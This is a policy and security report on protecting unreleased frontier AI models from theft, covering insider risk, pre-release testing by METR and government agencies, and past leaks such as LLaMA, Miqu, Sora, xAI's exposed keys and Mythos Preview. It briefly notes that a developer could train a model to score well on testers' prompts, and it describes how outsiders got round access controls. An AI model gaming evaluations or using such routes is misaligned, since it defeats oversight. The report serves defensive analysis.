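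Model 2's scores show why a general capability index can understate what an internal model is worth. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a month of progress. But on a test that uses past research problems from inside Anthropic, Model 2 correctly diagnosed 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A thief who wanted to speed up AI research would care more about the second result, although the advantage might be smaller on problems from outside Anthropic's own systems.

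### Why some models are never evaluated

Anthropic's inventory includes many models that the company considers low-risk almost regardless of their goals, because their abilities or use are so limited. This is a reasonable way to decide which models to check for sabotage, since a model that few people use has few chances to do damage. But it is a poor way to judge the risk of theft, because a thief could want a dangerous model even if only three researchers use it.

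Variants of released models are especially easy to overlook. A safety team may fine-tune a released model for a small experiment and skip the release evaluation because it doesn't plan to release the variant. If the developer uses test results to decide how strongly to protect a model, the variant may keep the ordinary level of protection even after fine-tuning has made it more dangerous. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends an automated check of every internal model's abilities, its access to company systems and what a thief could do with it.

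Evaluations also come late. Anthropic now reviews its strongest models before wide internal use, but thezvi reports that this review is much shorter than the pre-release review and relies mostly or entirely on tests of older checkpoints. For Model 2, the company first allowed limited use in settings with better controls. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted making errors in its security and evaluation processes during development. It did not think these errors posed a significant safety risk for that model, but wrote that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

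OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A developer may therefore learn how dangerous a model is only after employees have started using it, when the weights are already on internal servers.

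### Employees and contractors with access

Anthropic designed its weight security to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, but not "sophisticated insiders". The company defines these as people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Because the definition is based on access rather than technical skill, it covers many of the people whose jobs involve the weights. Anthropic does require a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, which makes it harder for one person to steal them.

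With this exclusion, Anthropic's description of its security suggests that its protection against insiders falls short of SL3, though *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at roughly that level. SL3 should withstand insider threats, and RAND's example of such an insider is a senior member of the research team. The exclusion still applied in August, when Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet protect its weights against sophisticated insiders and the strongest state attackers.

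Contractors are a larger group, though they normally have API access and not the weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access through Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Throughout that period, filters meant to block help with biological weapons were not running on these platforms, and the setting that disabled them also stopped their warnings from being logged. Anthropic later searched stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. These workers could not download a model, but they had a less restricted version of the service than the public did. In April 2026, some contractors also used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get into Mythos Preview.

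### Thefts and intrusions that did not take a model

In four known cases, outsiders or employees got into a developer's systems, took its documents or allegedly spied on it. None is known to have led to the theft of a model.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details about the company's technology from employees' discussions. The hacker reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board about the intrusion but not the public or the FBI, because it believed that the hacker was a private individual. Research discussions can therefore leak even when the model weights do not. Because outsiders may not hear of an intrusion for more than a year, the public list of cases is probably incomplete.

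According to the US Department of Justice, Google software engineer Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023, while secretly working with technology companies in China. A federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The files described the chips, networks and software in Google's AI data centres, not the weights of a model. Prosecutors said Ding had pasted material into a notes application on a company laptop and turned the notes into PDF files. That method works for documents, but not for terabytes of weights. Still, the case shows that an insider can take valuable material for months without being stopped.

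On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device was meant to record conversations. A recording could reveal research results, launch plans or the names of people with access to a model, but it would not contain the model itself.

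The same month, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but no weights, source code or customer conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules for security researchers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

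Cathedral's intrusion is some evidence that Anthropic separates its business systems from its models. It does not test the defences around the weights, because a thief who wanted the weights could keep going after the first 12 hours. Salary records and internal messages would help such a thief choose employees to bribe or deceive.

### Losing the methods as well as the weights

Three of the four cases involved technical documents or private discussions, and the fourth an alleged attempt to record meetings. Methods leak in exactly these ways. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worked with 20 experts to identify 44 ways of stealing them, using the same nine categories as RAND's earlier study of weights. Six of the 44 are new:

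- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- getting it from former employees
- poisoning training data so that a model later gives methods away

Experts at the study's workshop were most worried about spying through people, including employees who accidentally reveal too much. They thought even an amateur could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems. Limits on large data transfers do little to prevent such leaks.

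The potential loss is large. By one estimate, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some methods become easier to guess once a model is public. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, for example, competitors knew that training a model to reason at length could work. A spy who learns such an idea before release gains time.

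The five levels for protecting methods match RAND's five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it and builds on the corresponding protection for weights.

| Level | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Private AI systems for internal tests; software that detects intruders on important computers |
| 2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
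| 3 | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people; no personal devices for AI research; monitoring for unusual employee behaviour |
| 4 | Two people present for access to the most sensitive methods; remote work only from approved places; strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | No remote work on protected methods; nobody with access to more than one top compartment; on-site living quarters |

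The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, but the last two would change how a laboratory works. The experts largely agreed that strong protection was necessary against capable states and would be expensive, but they disagreed about when it was worth the cost. A company can also choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods.

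Internal AI agents make compartments harder to maintain. A coding assistant is more useful if it can search all of the company's code, but it may show employees material from projects they are not allowed to see. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban coding assistants that do not run locally. A company whose models write most of its code could have to change how it does much of its daily work.

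As Banerjee pointed out, an internal model can also reveal the developer's methods if it was trained on internal documents. The framework therefore calls for controls on using sensitive methods as training data from level 2 upwards. Without such controls, a model built only for the company's own researchers could be worth more to a rival developer than a stronger model built for the public.

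## What do outside testers and governments receive before release, and what does that risk?

Developers also let outsiders use unreleased models. Research organisations test them for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, and government agencies want to know what a model can do before adversaries can use it. These testers can find problems the developer missed, but each one adds more people who know about the model and more accounts that a thief could take over.

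### Forms of access

Testers usually work through the developer's API, so they never hold the weights, but the access it gives them varies widely. The table lists forms of access roughly from least to most exposing. Its last column is inferred from what each form allows.

| Form of access | What the tester gets | What a thief could gain through the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered API | The model with the safeguards that customers will have | Early use of the future product |
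| API without refusals | A helpful-only version, or one with its filters off | Attack code or dangerous instructions, until the developer closes the account |
| Visible reasoning | The full text the model generates while working on an answer | Better material for distillation than customers can get |
| Fine-tuning | An altered version, trained on the developer's servers | A model adapted to the thief's purpose, until the developer deletes it |
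| Work on company premises | Some internal systems, documents and contact with staff | Methods, plans and knowledge of the company's defences |
| Weights | A complete copy of the model | A copy that the developer cannot revoke |

One tester may get several of these. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning, all through the API. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide for its coding agent and answered a questionnaire about risk. METR therefore saw much that customers could not, but the weights stayed with OpenAI. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement and let OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve its public post.

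The forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argues that testers need deep access to judge the danger of stolen weights, because a thief with the weights has full access. It recommends sharing a version without filters or harmlessness training and, ideally, letting testers fine-tune it. Anthropic's cybersecurity test of Claude Opus 5.5 supports this, because a tester with an ordinary account would have seen only the safeguards blocking every task.

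Even a filtered account reveals some information, and the same post warns that early sharing could leak release dates, product features, abilities and examples of the model misbehaving. METR guards against such leaks with six levels of confidentiality, described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename and keep the developer's name and the testing dates secret. METR designed these rules mainly to prevent careless conversation and leaks from its own computer systems, but they also limit what a disloyal employee could reveal.

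### How long testers get

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is the most complete list of testing periods. The blogger compiled it with Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results. Most entries quote the developer's system card or METR's report. The table gives a selection, including tests by two government institutes, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI.

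| Model and release date | Tester | Documented period |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Access from 10 July; three weeks of testing |
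| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | Access from 22 September |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of simulated attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
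| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio (biosecurity) | 8 days |

Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. GPT-5 is the only model in the table whose testing could have met this standard. There were 20 weekdays from 10 July until the day before its release, though METR's active work took only three weeks and its access may have ended early. AISI had less than a sixth of the recommended time for Opus 4.6.

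Short testing periods affect the results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, twelve days before release. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Anthropic described its arrangement with testers of Sonnet 4.5 as "fairly short notice".

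Three days may still be enough for a useful check if the testers know the previous model well. Opus 4.6 came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and AISI could presumably reuse much of its earlier work. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for evaluators, also mentions 20 business days, but for "substantially novel systems". However, nobody knows in advance whether a new model is substantially novel, and the tests are partly meant to find that out.

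Outside testing used to start earlier. OpenAI recruited GPT-4's testers long before release, and GPT-4o's testers had snapshots of the model about two and a half months before its release. But these testers were individual experts trying out a model in training, and how long each had access is unknown. The list also covers only models with a published duration, so it may not represent the whole industry.

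A thief has only a brief opportunity to steal a model through an organisation that tests it for a week. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for weeks before the company announced it. A developer's own employees and agents probably account for much more of the exposure than outside testers do, unless the developer leaves testers' accounts open afterwards.

### What four companies gave METR

METR got much deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model or models and see their raw reasoning. Each also shared confidential information about the models' abilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its models were improving.

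METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then chose which of its confidential details to redact or anonymise, and METR wrote a joint public report. METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Any company could also leave the project without public notice before approving the use of its information.

The companies had no right to approve the final publication, unlike with GPT-5.6 Sol. They received a draft a week in advance, and METR made small corrections and additions in response. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies still influenced the report. It rarely fought redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to the assessment.

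According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one METR researcher also spent some weeks working inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. An Anthropic employee had started this project separately. It is the clearest documented example of access on company premises, and it probably revealed more about the company's defences than any API account would.

In the pilot, METR assessed companies at a chosen time instead of waiting for a product launch, so it could examine models that the companies might never release. Such a review can also cover a model very early. Anthropic's staff got their first version of Mythos Preview in the second week of the period METR studied.

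### The executive order of June 2026

Until 2026, the US government tested unreleased models mainly through CAISI, under voluntary agreements that began in 2024. In May 2026, CAISI added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partners, Anthropic and OpenAI, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Soon afterwards, CAISI had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on a new policy, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

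President Trump signed that policy, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyberattack abilities exceed a threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government then choose trusted partners who get the model early, mainly to protect critical infrastructure.

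The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to "other trusted partners", which comes before public release. Many summaries, including the one from Axios, instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does, so a covered model may spend far more than 30 days with outsiders first. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advised companies to plan for the review and customers to prepare for delays.

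The 30 days depend on a planned release to partners, so the order also provides no review period for a model that stays inside the company. The developer can ask whether such a model is covered, but the order sets no date for government access. The review period would therefore leave out models such as Anthropic's Model 2, which METR's approach could include.

The order covers security conditions in part of one sentence, which makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. It sets no minimum level of protection and doesn't specify whether officials should use the developer's servers or receive a copy of the weights. The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, expected companies to negotiate these points, including how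 weights and trade secrets are handled and who the recipients are.

Another part of the order could add many more users. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Many of these organisations are easy to hack. A hospital would presumably use a hosted model, so an intruder there could not copy the weights but might still be able to use the model under the hospital's name.

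Participation is voluntary, and this section of the order cannot be used to create a mandatory licence or approval. However, Levi and colleagues note that companies that decline may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

### The NSA and the unpublished framework

The director of the NSA, America's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models the order covers, after consulting other officials. The tests and the threshold are classified. CAISI has no named role, although its parent department, Commerce, is consulted. By late August, the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were participating.

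The NSA is an unusual tester because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. It has strong reasons to want a model good at finding software flaws, and it has long experience of guarding secrets. But it is also a prime target for foreign intelligence services. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about architecture, training data and the results of simulated attacks. The answers could help a spy even if the government never held the model's weights.

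The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). What outsiders know of the final version comes mostly from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, reported these terms:

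- The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither clearly.
- During the 30-day review, it limits employees' access to the models.
- It calls for storing the models in high-security environments and keeping detailed logs of who uses them.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, instead of a single office.

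Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This keeps early checkpoints out of the review and makes the results more relevant to the final product, but it leaves the developer less time to fix problems the reviewers find.

The reported precautions are sensible, but the reference to storage suggests that the government might hold copies of some models, which would create another place from which a thief could take the weights. The published order is also compatible with keeping the models in the developer's own secure data centre, which would avoid this added risk.

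Secrecy also makes the framework hard for companies to follow. Companies at the August meeting could not scan or photograph it and were relying on memory, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from 9 September. They still did not know exactly which models it covered or who would review them. Most smaller and open-source developers had not seen the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 25 organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish it. The administration later withheld key documents from a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

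The government has reasons to keep its tests classified, since they could show attackers which abilities it fears and which it has not thought of. But rules on logging, storage and staff access are less sensitive. Publishing them would let outside experts look for gaps and show smaller developers what they have to prepare.

The government's influence over access has gone beyond testing. In June it asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now need government approval for their lists of early-access partners. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagree.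 Government approval could keep out a partner whose foreign ties a company had overlooked. It also means that more officials know who has access to which model, and that information would be useful to a spy.

### Britain's place in the queue

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until US agencies had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This reason concerned the order of access rather than any weakness in AISI's security.

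Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI and offered it only to American organisations. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) linked the request to these models in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Once the models were on sale, AISI could open an account like any other customer, but it would not automatically get versions without safeguards.

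The administration reversed its request within weeks. Developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to a Reuters story in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which was based on a Telegraph report of 11 October. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days and point out that AISI cannot compel companies to share models and depends on their goodwill.

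Testing in sequence adds security risk because the model spends longer under review. If US agencies take their full 30 days and AISI then takes 20 business days, or four weeks, the reviews last 58 days. If both test at the same time, the same people get access to the model, but the reviews last 30 days.

### Scrutiny against secrecy

Longer and deeper tests find more flaws. Testers who have more time can design experiments for a particular model, repeat surprising results and check whether a failure came from the model or from their own software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI's pre-release evaluations with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers who can fix such flaws before launch protect their customers from them.

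Outside testing requires more people, accounts and time. Third-party access is a real risk, because outside contractors have already got into a restricted model through a vendor's platform. Testing also takes up the developer's staff time. Anthropic reported that working with METR required significant scientific and engineering support.

Some kinds of extra scrutiny add more risk than others. Letting five METR researchers keep their API accounts for four weeks instead of one adds no people or copies, and the additional risk is probably small if the company is using the model internally during those weeks anyway. Sending the weights to a new agency adds a permanent target, even if the agency tests for only a day. Delaying the release prolongs the exposure of every copy and account, including those not used for the tests.

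A developer that wants 20 business days of testing without lengthening the window before release has to start the tests earlier, while it is still training the model and using it internally. Testers then examine an unfinished model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, for example, and its results may not fully apply to the version that customers got. One compromise is to let testers prepare with an early checkpoint and repeat the most important tests on the final one.

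### Testing on the developer's own systems

The worst risk is an extra copy of the weights, which developers can avoid by having testers work with the model where it is hosted. API testing already works this way, and the developer can close each tester's account when the test ends. The developer also knows who each tester is, so it could notice misuse more easily than among millions of customers.

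Shared software makes such tests faster to set up. AISI's open-source testing framework, Inspect, is already used by several other national institutes and independent evaluators, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. METR has published Hawk, a platform for running many evaluations in the cloud, and at least one government unit uses it. In principle, a tester could send a standard package of tests for the developer to run on its own machines, but the tester would then have to trust the developer to run them faithfully and report every result.

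When outsiders test a model on the developer's servers, the developer also sees their prompts. For METR this is mostly an inconvenience, although a developer could train a model to do well on prompts it has seen. The NSA may find it unacceptable, because its prompts could reveal classified tests or the flaws it most wants to find. Running the model in a classified cloud, as Anthropic already does with Claude Gov, would hide the prompts from most of the developer's staff. But the government and the cloud company would then have to protect another complete copy of the weights at least as well as the developer does.

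A researcher working inside the company, as one from METR did at Anthropic, can examine internal systems without taking data away. This gives access to only one more person, whom the company can vet and supervise. But the researcher depends on the company's cooperation and may see methods that an API would hide, so the arrangement suits a study of internal safeguards better than a routine test of a model's abilities.

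In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as testers in the government's programme. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. The Federation objects that the NSA both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Federal agencies would still make the final decision under the proposal, which also asks the standards agency NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

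An additional assessor takes time and means more people with access, as the proposal partly acknowledges. The added security risk would be smaller if the centres replaced some of the officials from different agencies who now take part in the review, or shared one closely monitored test environment with them. If each agency and research centre received its own copy of the model, the independent check would create several new places from which the model could be stolen.

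## How have restricted and unreleased models leaked so far?

In four of the eight cases in the table, someone the developer had trusted with a model apparently passed it on or helped others use it. The other four began with a mistake, such as leaving a password where anyone could read it. None of the eight is known to have involved a hacker who broke into the developer's own servers and copied the weights.

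| Case | Kind of loss | Route | What the developer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (Meta), March 2023 | Weight theft | Probably an approved researcher | Ask websites to remove links |
| "Miqu" (Mistral), January 2024 | Weight theft | A customer's employee | Ask the website to remove the files |
| Sora (OpenAI), November 2024 | Unauthorised use | Invited testers | Shut off access |
| First xAI key, March to April 2025 | Possible unauthorised use of at least 60 models | Staff error | Cancel the key |
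| Second xAI key, July 2025 | Possible unauthorised use of at least 52 models | Error by a government employee | Cancel the key |
| Draft about Claude Mythos, March 2026 | Leaked information | Staff error | Close the file store |
| Source code of Claude Code, March 2026 | Leaked information | Staff error | Withdraw the faulty release |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Unauthorised use | A vendor's contractor | Shut off access |

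### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Only researchers whose applications Meta approved could download the weights. By 3 March, somebody had posted a link to the files on the anonymous message board 4chan. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, this made LLaMA the most powerful language model that anyone could download. It matched or beat some much larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, on standard tests. At 2 bytes per parameter, the biggest version took up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop's drive.

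The leaker had advertised this leak, so nobody had to detect it. But Meta could do little to stop the files from spreading, because people were sharing them over BitTorrent. BitTorrent users who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so there was no central server to shut down. A Meta spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had got the worst of both worlds, since most of the public still had no access but every malicious user who looked for the model could find it.

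In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the LLaMA leak (U.S. Senate letter, 2023). They reported that LLaMA would write a message posing as someone's son and asking for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They also mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and soon took down because it gave false and troubling answers. Meta could not withdraw the leaked weights in the same way. The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, and whether it had considered giving them access through an API or a closed test environment instead.

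A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 and given the resulting model to a few early-access customers. On about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a compressed copy on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that users soon suspected the model was Mistral's because it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. They guessed that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized", since quantisation is a way of compressing weights.

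Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of the customers. The copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace it. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution" rather than demanding that Hugging Face remove the files. Removal would have achieved little, because another user had already published an uncompressed version. At least one machine-learning researcher expected fine-tuned versions to follow.

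Mensch called the leaked model old, but the customer's copy was still valuable. Mistral had finished pretraining the model on the day it released its first public one, in September 2023. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in most early tests the leaked model did at least as well as Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published.

### The artists' release of Sora

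On 26 November 2024, a group of artists with early access to OpenAI's unreleased video model Sora shared that access on Hugging Face, with an open letter to "corporate AI overlords". The public could then generate clips of up to ten seconds, and many people posted the results online. OpenAI had invited artists to try Sora, and said that hundreds had contributed to its development. The group believed that OpenAI was using them for publicity, and objected that it controlled and approved everything they made with the tool.

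The artists had announced what they were doing, so OpenAI could respond quickly. Futurism's *Sora Wounds* reports that OpenAI shut off access after three hours. People kept the videos they had already made but could not make more. OpenAI also appears to have blocked Sora for all early-access users, including those uninvolved in the protest, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024). Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, considered the leak much less damaging than a leak of the model's code and weights.

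### Two keys to xAI's models

In early 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left an API key in a public folder on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. An API key is a password that lets a program connect to a model, and KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that this one gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models. They included an unreleased version of xAI's chatbot Grok, a research version, and models that seemed built for work with internal data from SpaceX and Tesla.

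GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed passwords, alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked 59 days later, on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to submit the problem through xAI's programme for reporting security flaws. The folder disappeared from GitHub a few hours later, but anyone who had already copied the key could keep using it until xAI cancelled it.

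In July, a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, the US government's cost-cutting office, accidentally published another key. The person had long worked for Musk's companies. According to CPO Magazine, the key gave access to at least 52 models xAI was developing, and GitGuardian again noticed it. Delaney and Acharya cite the case as an example of how an internal mistake can expose unreleased models.

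KrebsOnSecurity mentions no misuse of the first key, but discreet misuse would have been hard to spot because requests made with the key appeared to come from its owner. Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who publicised the exposure, also warned that models trained on a company's private data might reveal some of it in their answers. If so, an intruder with such a key could learn about SpaceX or Tesla as well as xAI.

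### Claude Mythos Preview

Information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview leaked before the company announced the model. The system that stored files for the company's website made uploads public by default, and staff had not marked some of them private. Anyone with some technical knowledge could therefore retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files without logging in. Many were discarded images and logos, but one was a draft blog post about a model called Mythos. According to the draft, Mythos was the most capable model Anthropic had trained and posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

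Fortune informed Anthropic of the leak on 26 March 2026, after asking a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge to examine the material. Anthropic closed the file store that day and blamed "human error", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. It also confirmed that it was testing a new model with early-access customers. The official announcement came twelve days later, though the blog post *Claude Mythos* incorrectly gives the gap as nine days. The leak didn't give anyone access to the model, but it revealed to potential thieves that a model with unusual cyberattack abilities existed and that organisations outside Anthropic could already use it.

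By 31 March, Anthropic had made another publishing mistake. Fortune (2026) reported that a release of Claude Code had included around 500,000 lines of the coding tool's own source code. Anthropic again blamed human error and said that the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or passwords. The code did not contain a model, but it showed competitors the software that Anthropic had built around its models.

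The more serious incident began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and offered it to a small group of partners. The group consisted of eleven named organisations and around 40 others, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). A handful of people started using the model without permission the same day, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) revealed on 21 April. They belonged to a private online channel for people who hunt for information about unreleased AI models.

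One member of the channel worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group found the model by combining this person's login with information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. The group then used the model regularly for two weeks. According to Tech Brew (2026), its members avoided cyberattacks so that Anthropic would not notice them, and built simple websites instead. Bloomberg's source said that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration that supported its claim about Mythos, but nobody has publicly confirmed the claim about the other models.

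Anthropic may have learned of the intrusion from Bloomberg, since its first statement said only that it was "investigating a report". The group still had access when Bloomberg published the story, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). VKTR noted soon afterwards that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether its access had been cut off, or whether it had used the model's offensive abilities.

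Anthropic said on 22 April that it had found no evidence of activity beyond its vendors' systems or of any effect on its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. The contractors who got into Mythos Preview that month through a flaw in a data-collection platform were probably part of the same incident, although early reports described only a contractor's login and a good guess.

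Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 200 partner organisations six weeks after Bloomberg's story, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

### Why the later leaks were easier to stop

LLaMA and Miqu leaked as weights because Meta and Mistral had given the weights to outsiders. OpenAI's artists and Anthropic's contractor were no more trustworthy than those outsiders, but they could share only their account access because OpenAI and Anthropic had kept the models on servers they controlled, much as the two senators had suggested to Meta.

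Hosting matters more as the number of users grows. David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners probably had access to Mythos Preview, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. If each of n people with access has an independent probability p of passing that access on, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were one in a thousand, the chance would be about 5% with 50 people and 86% with 2,000. Careful vetting reduces p, but the developer does not choose its partners' employees or its vendors' contractors.

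With so many users, a leak is likely, so it matters that the developer can end it. But somebody has to notice it first, and that can take a long time. OpenAI ended the Sora leak within three hours, but the artists had made it public themselves. The intruders in Mythos Preview had access for at least 14 days, and the first xAI key worked for at least 59 days after GitGuardian's first warning. The Mythos Preview intruders built websites, but two weeks would have been long enough to build up a stock of attack tools.

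The Mythos case also shows that a developer's own controls are not enough if a vendor's are weaker. Anthropic had limited the model to selected organisations, but the group got in through a company that worked for Anthropic rather than through Anthropic's own systems. Ram Varadarajan of the security company Acalvio described access controls as "a policy, not an architecture". A rule about who may use a model works only if the vendor's computers enforce it too.

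Publicity may have added to the risk. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck thought Anthropic's marketing had, in effect, challenged outsiders to get in. But the group was already looking for unreleased models, and Anthropic could hardly have recruited dozens of partners to repair critical software without many people hearing about it.

### What public cases leave out

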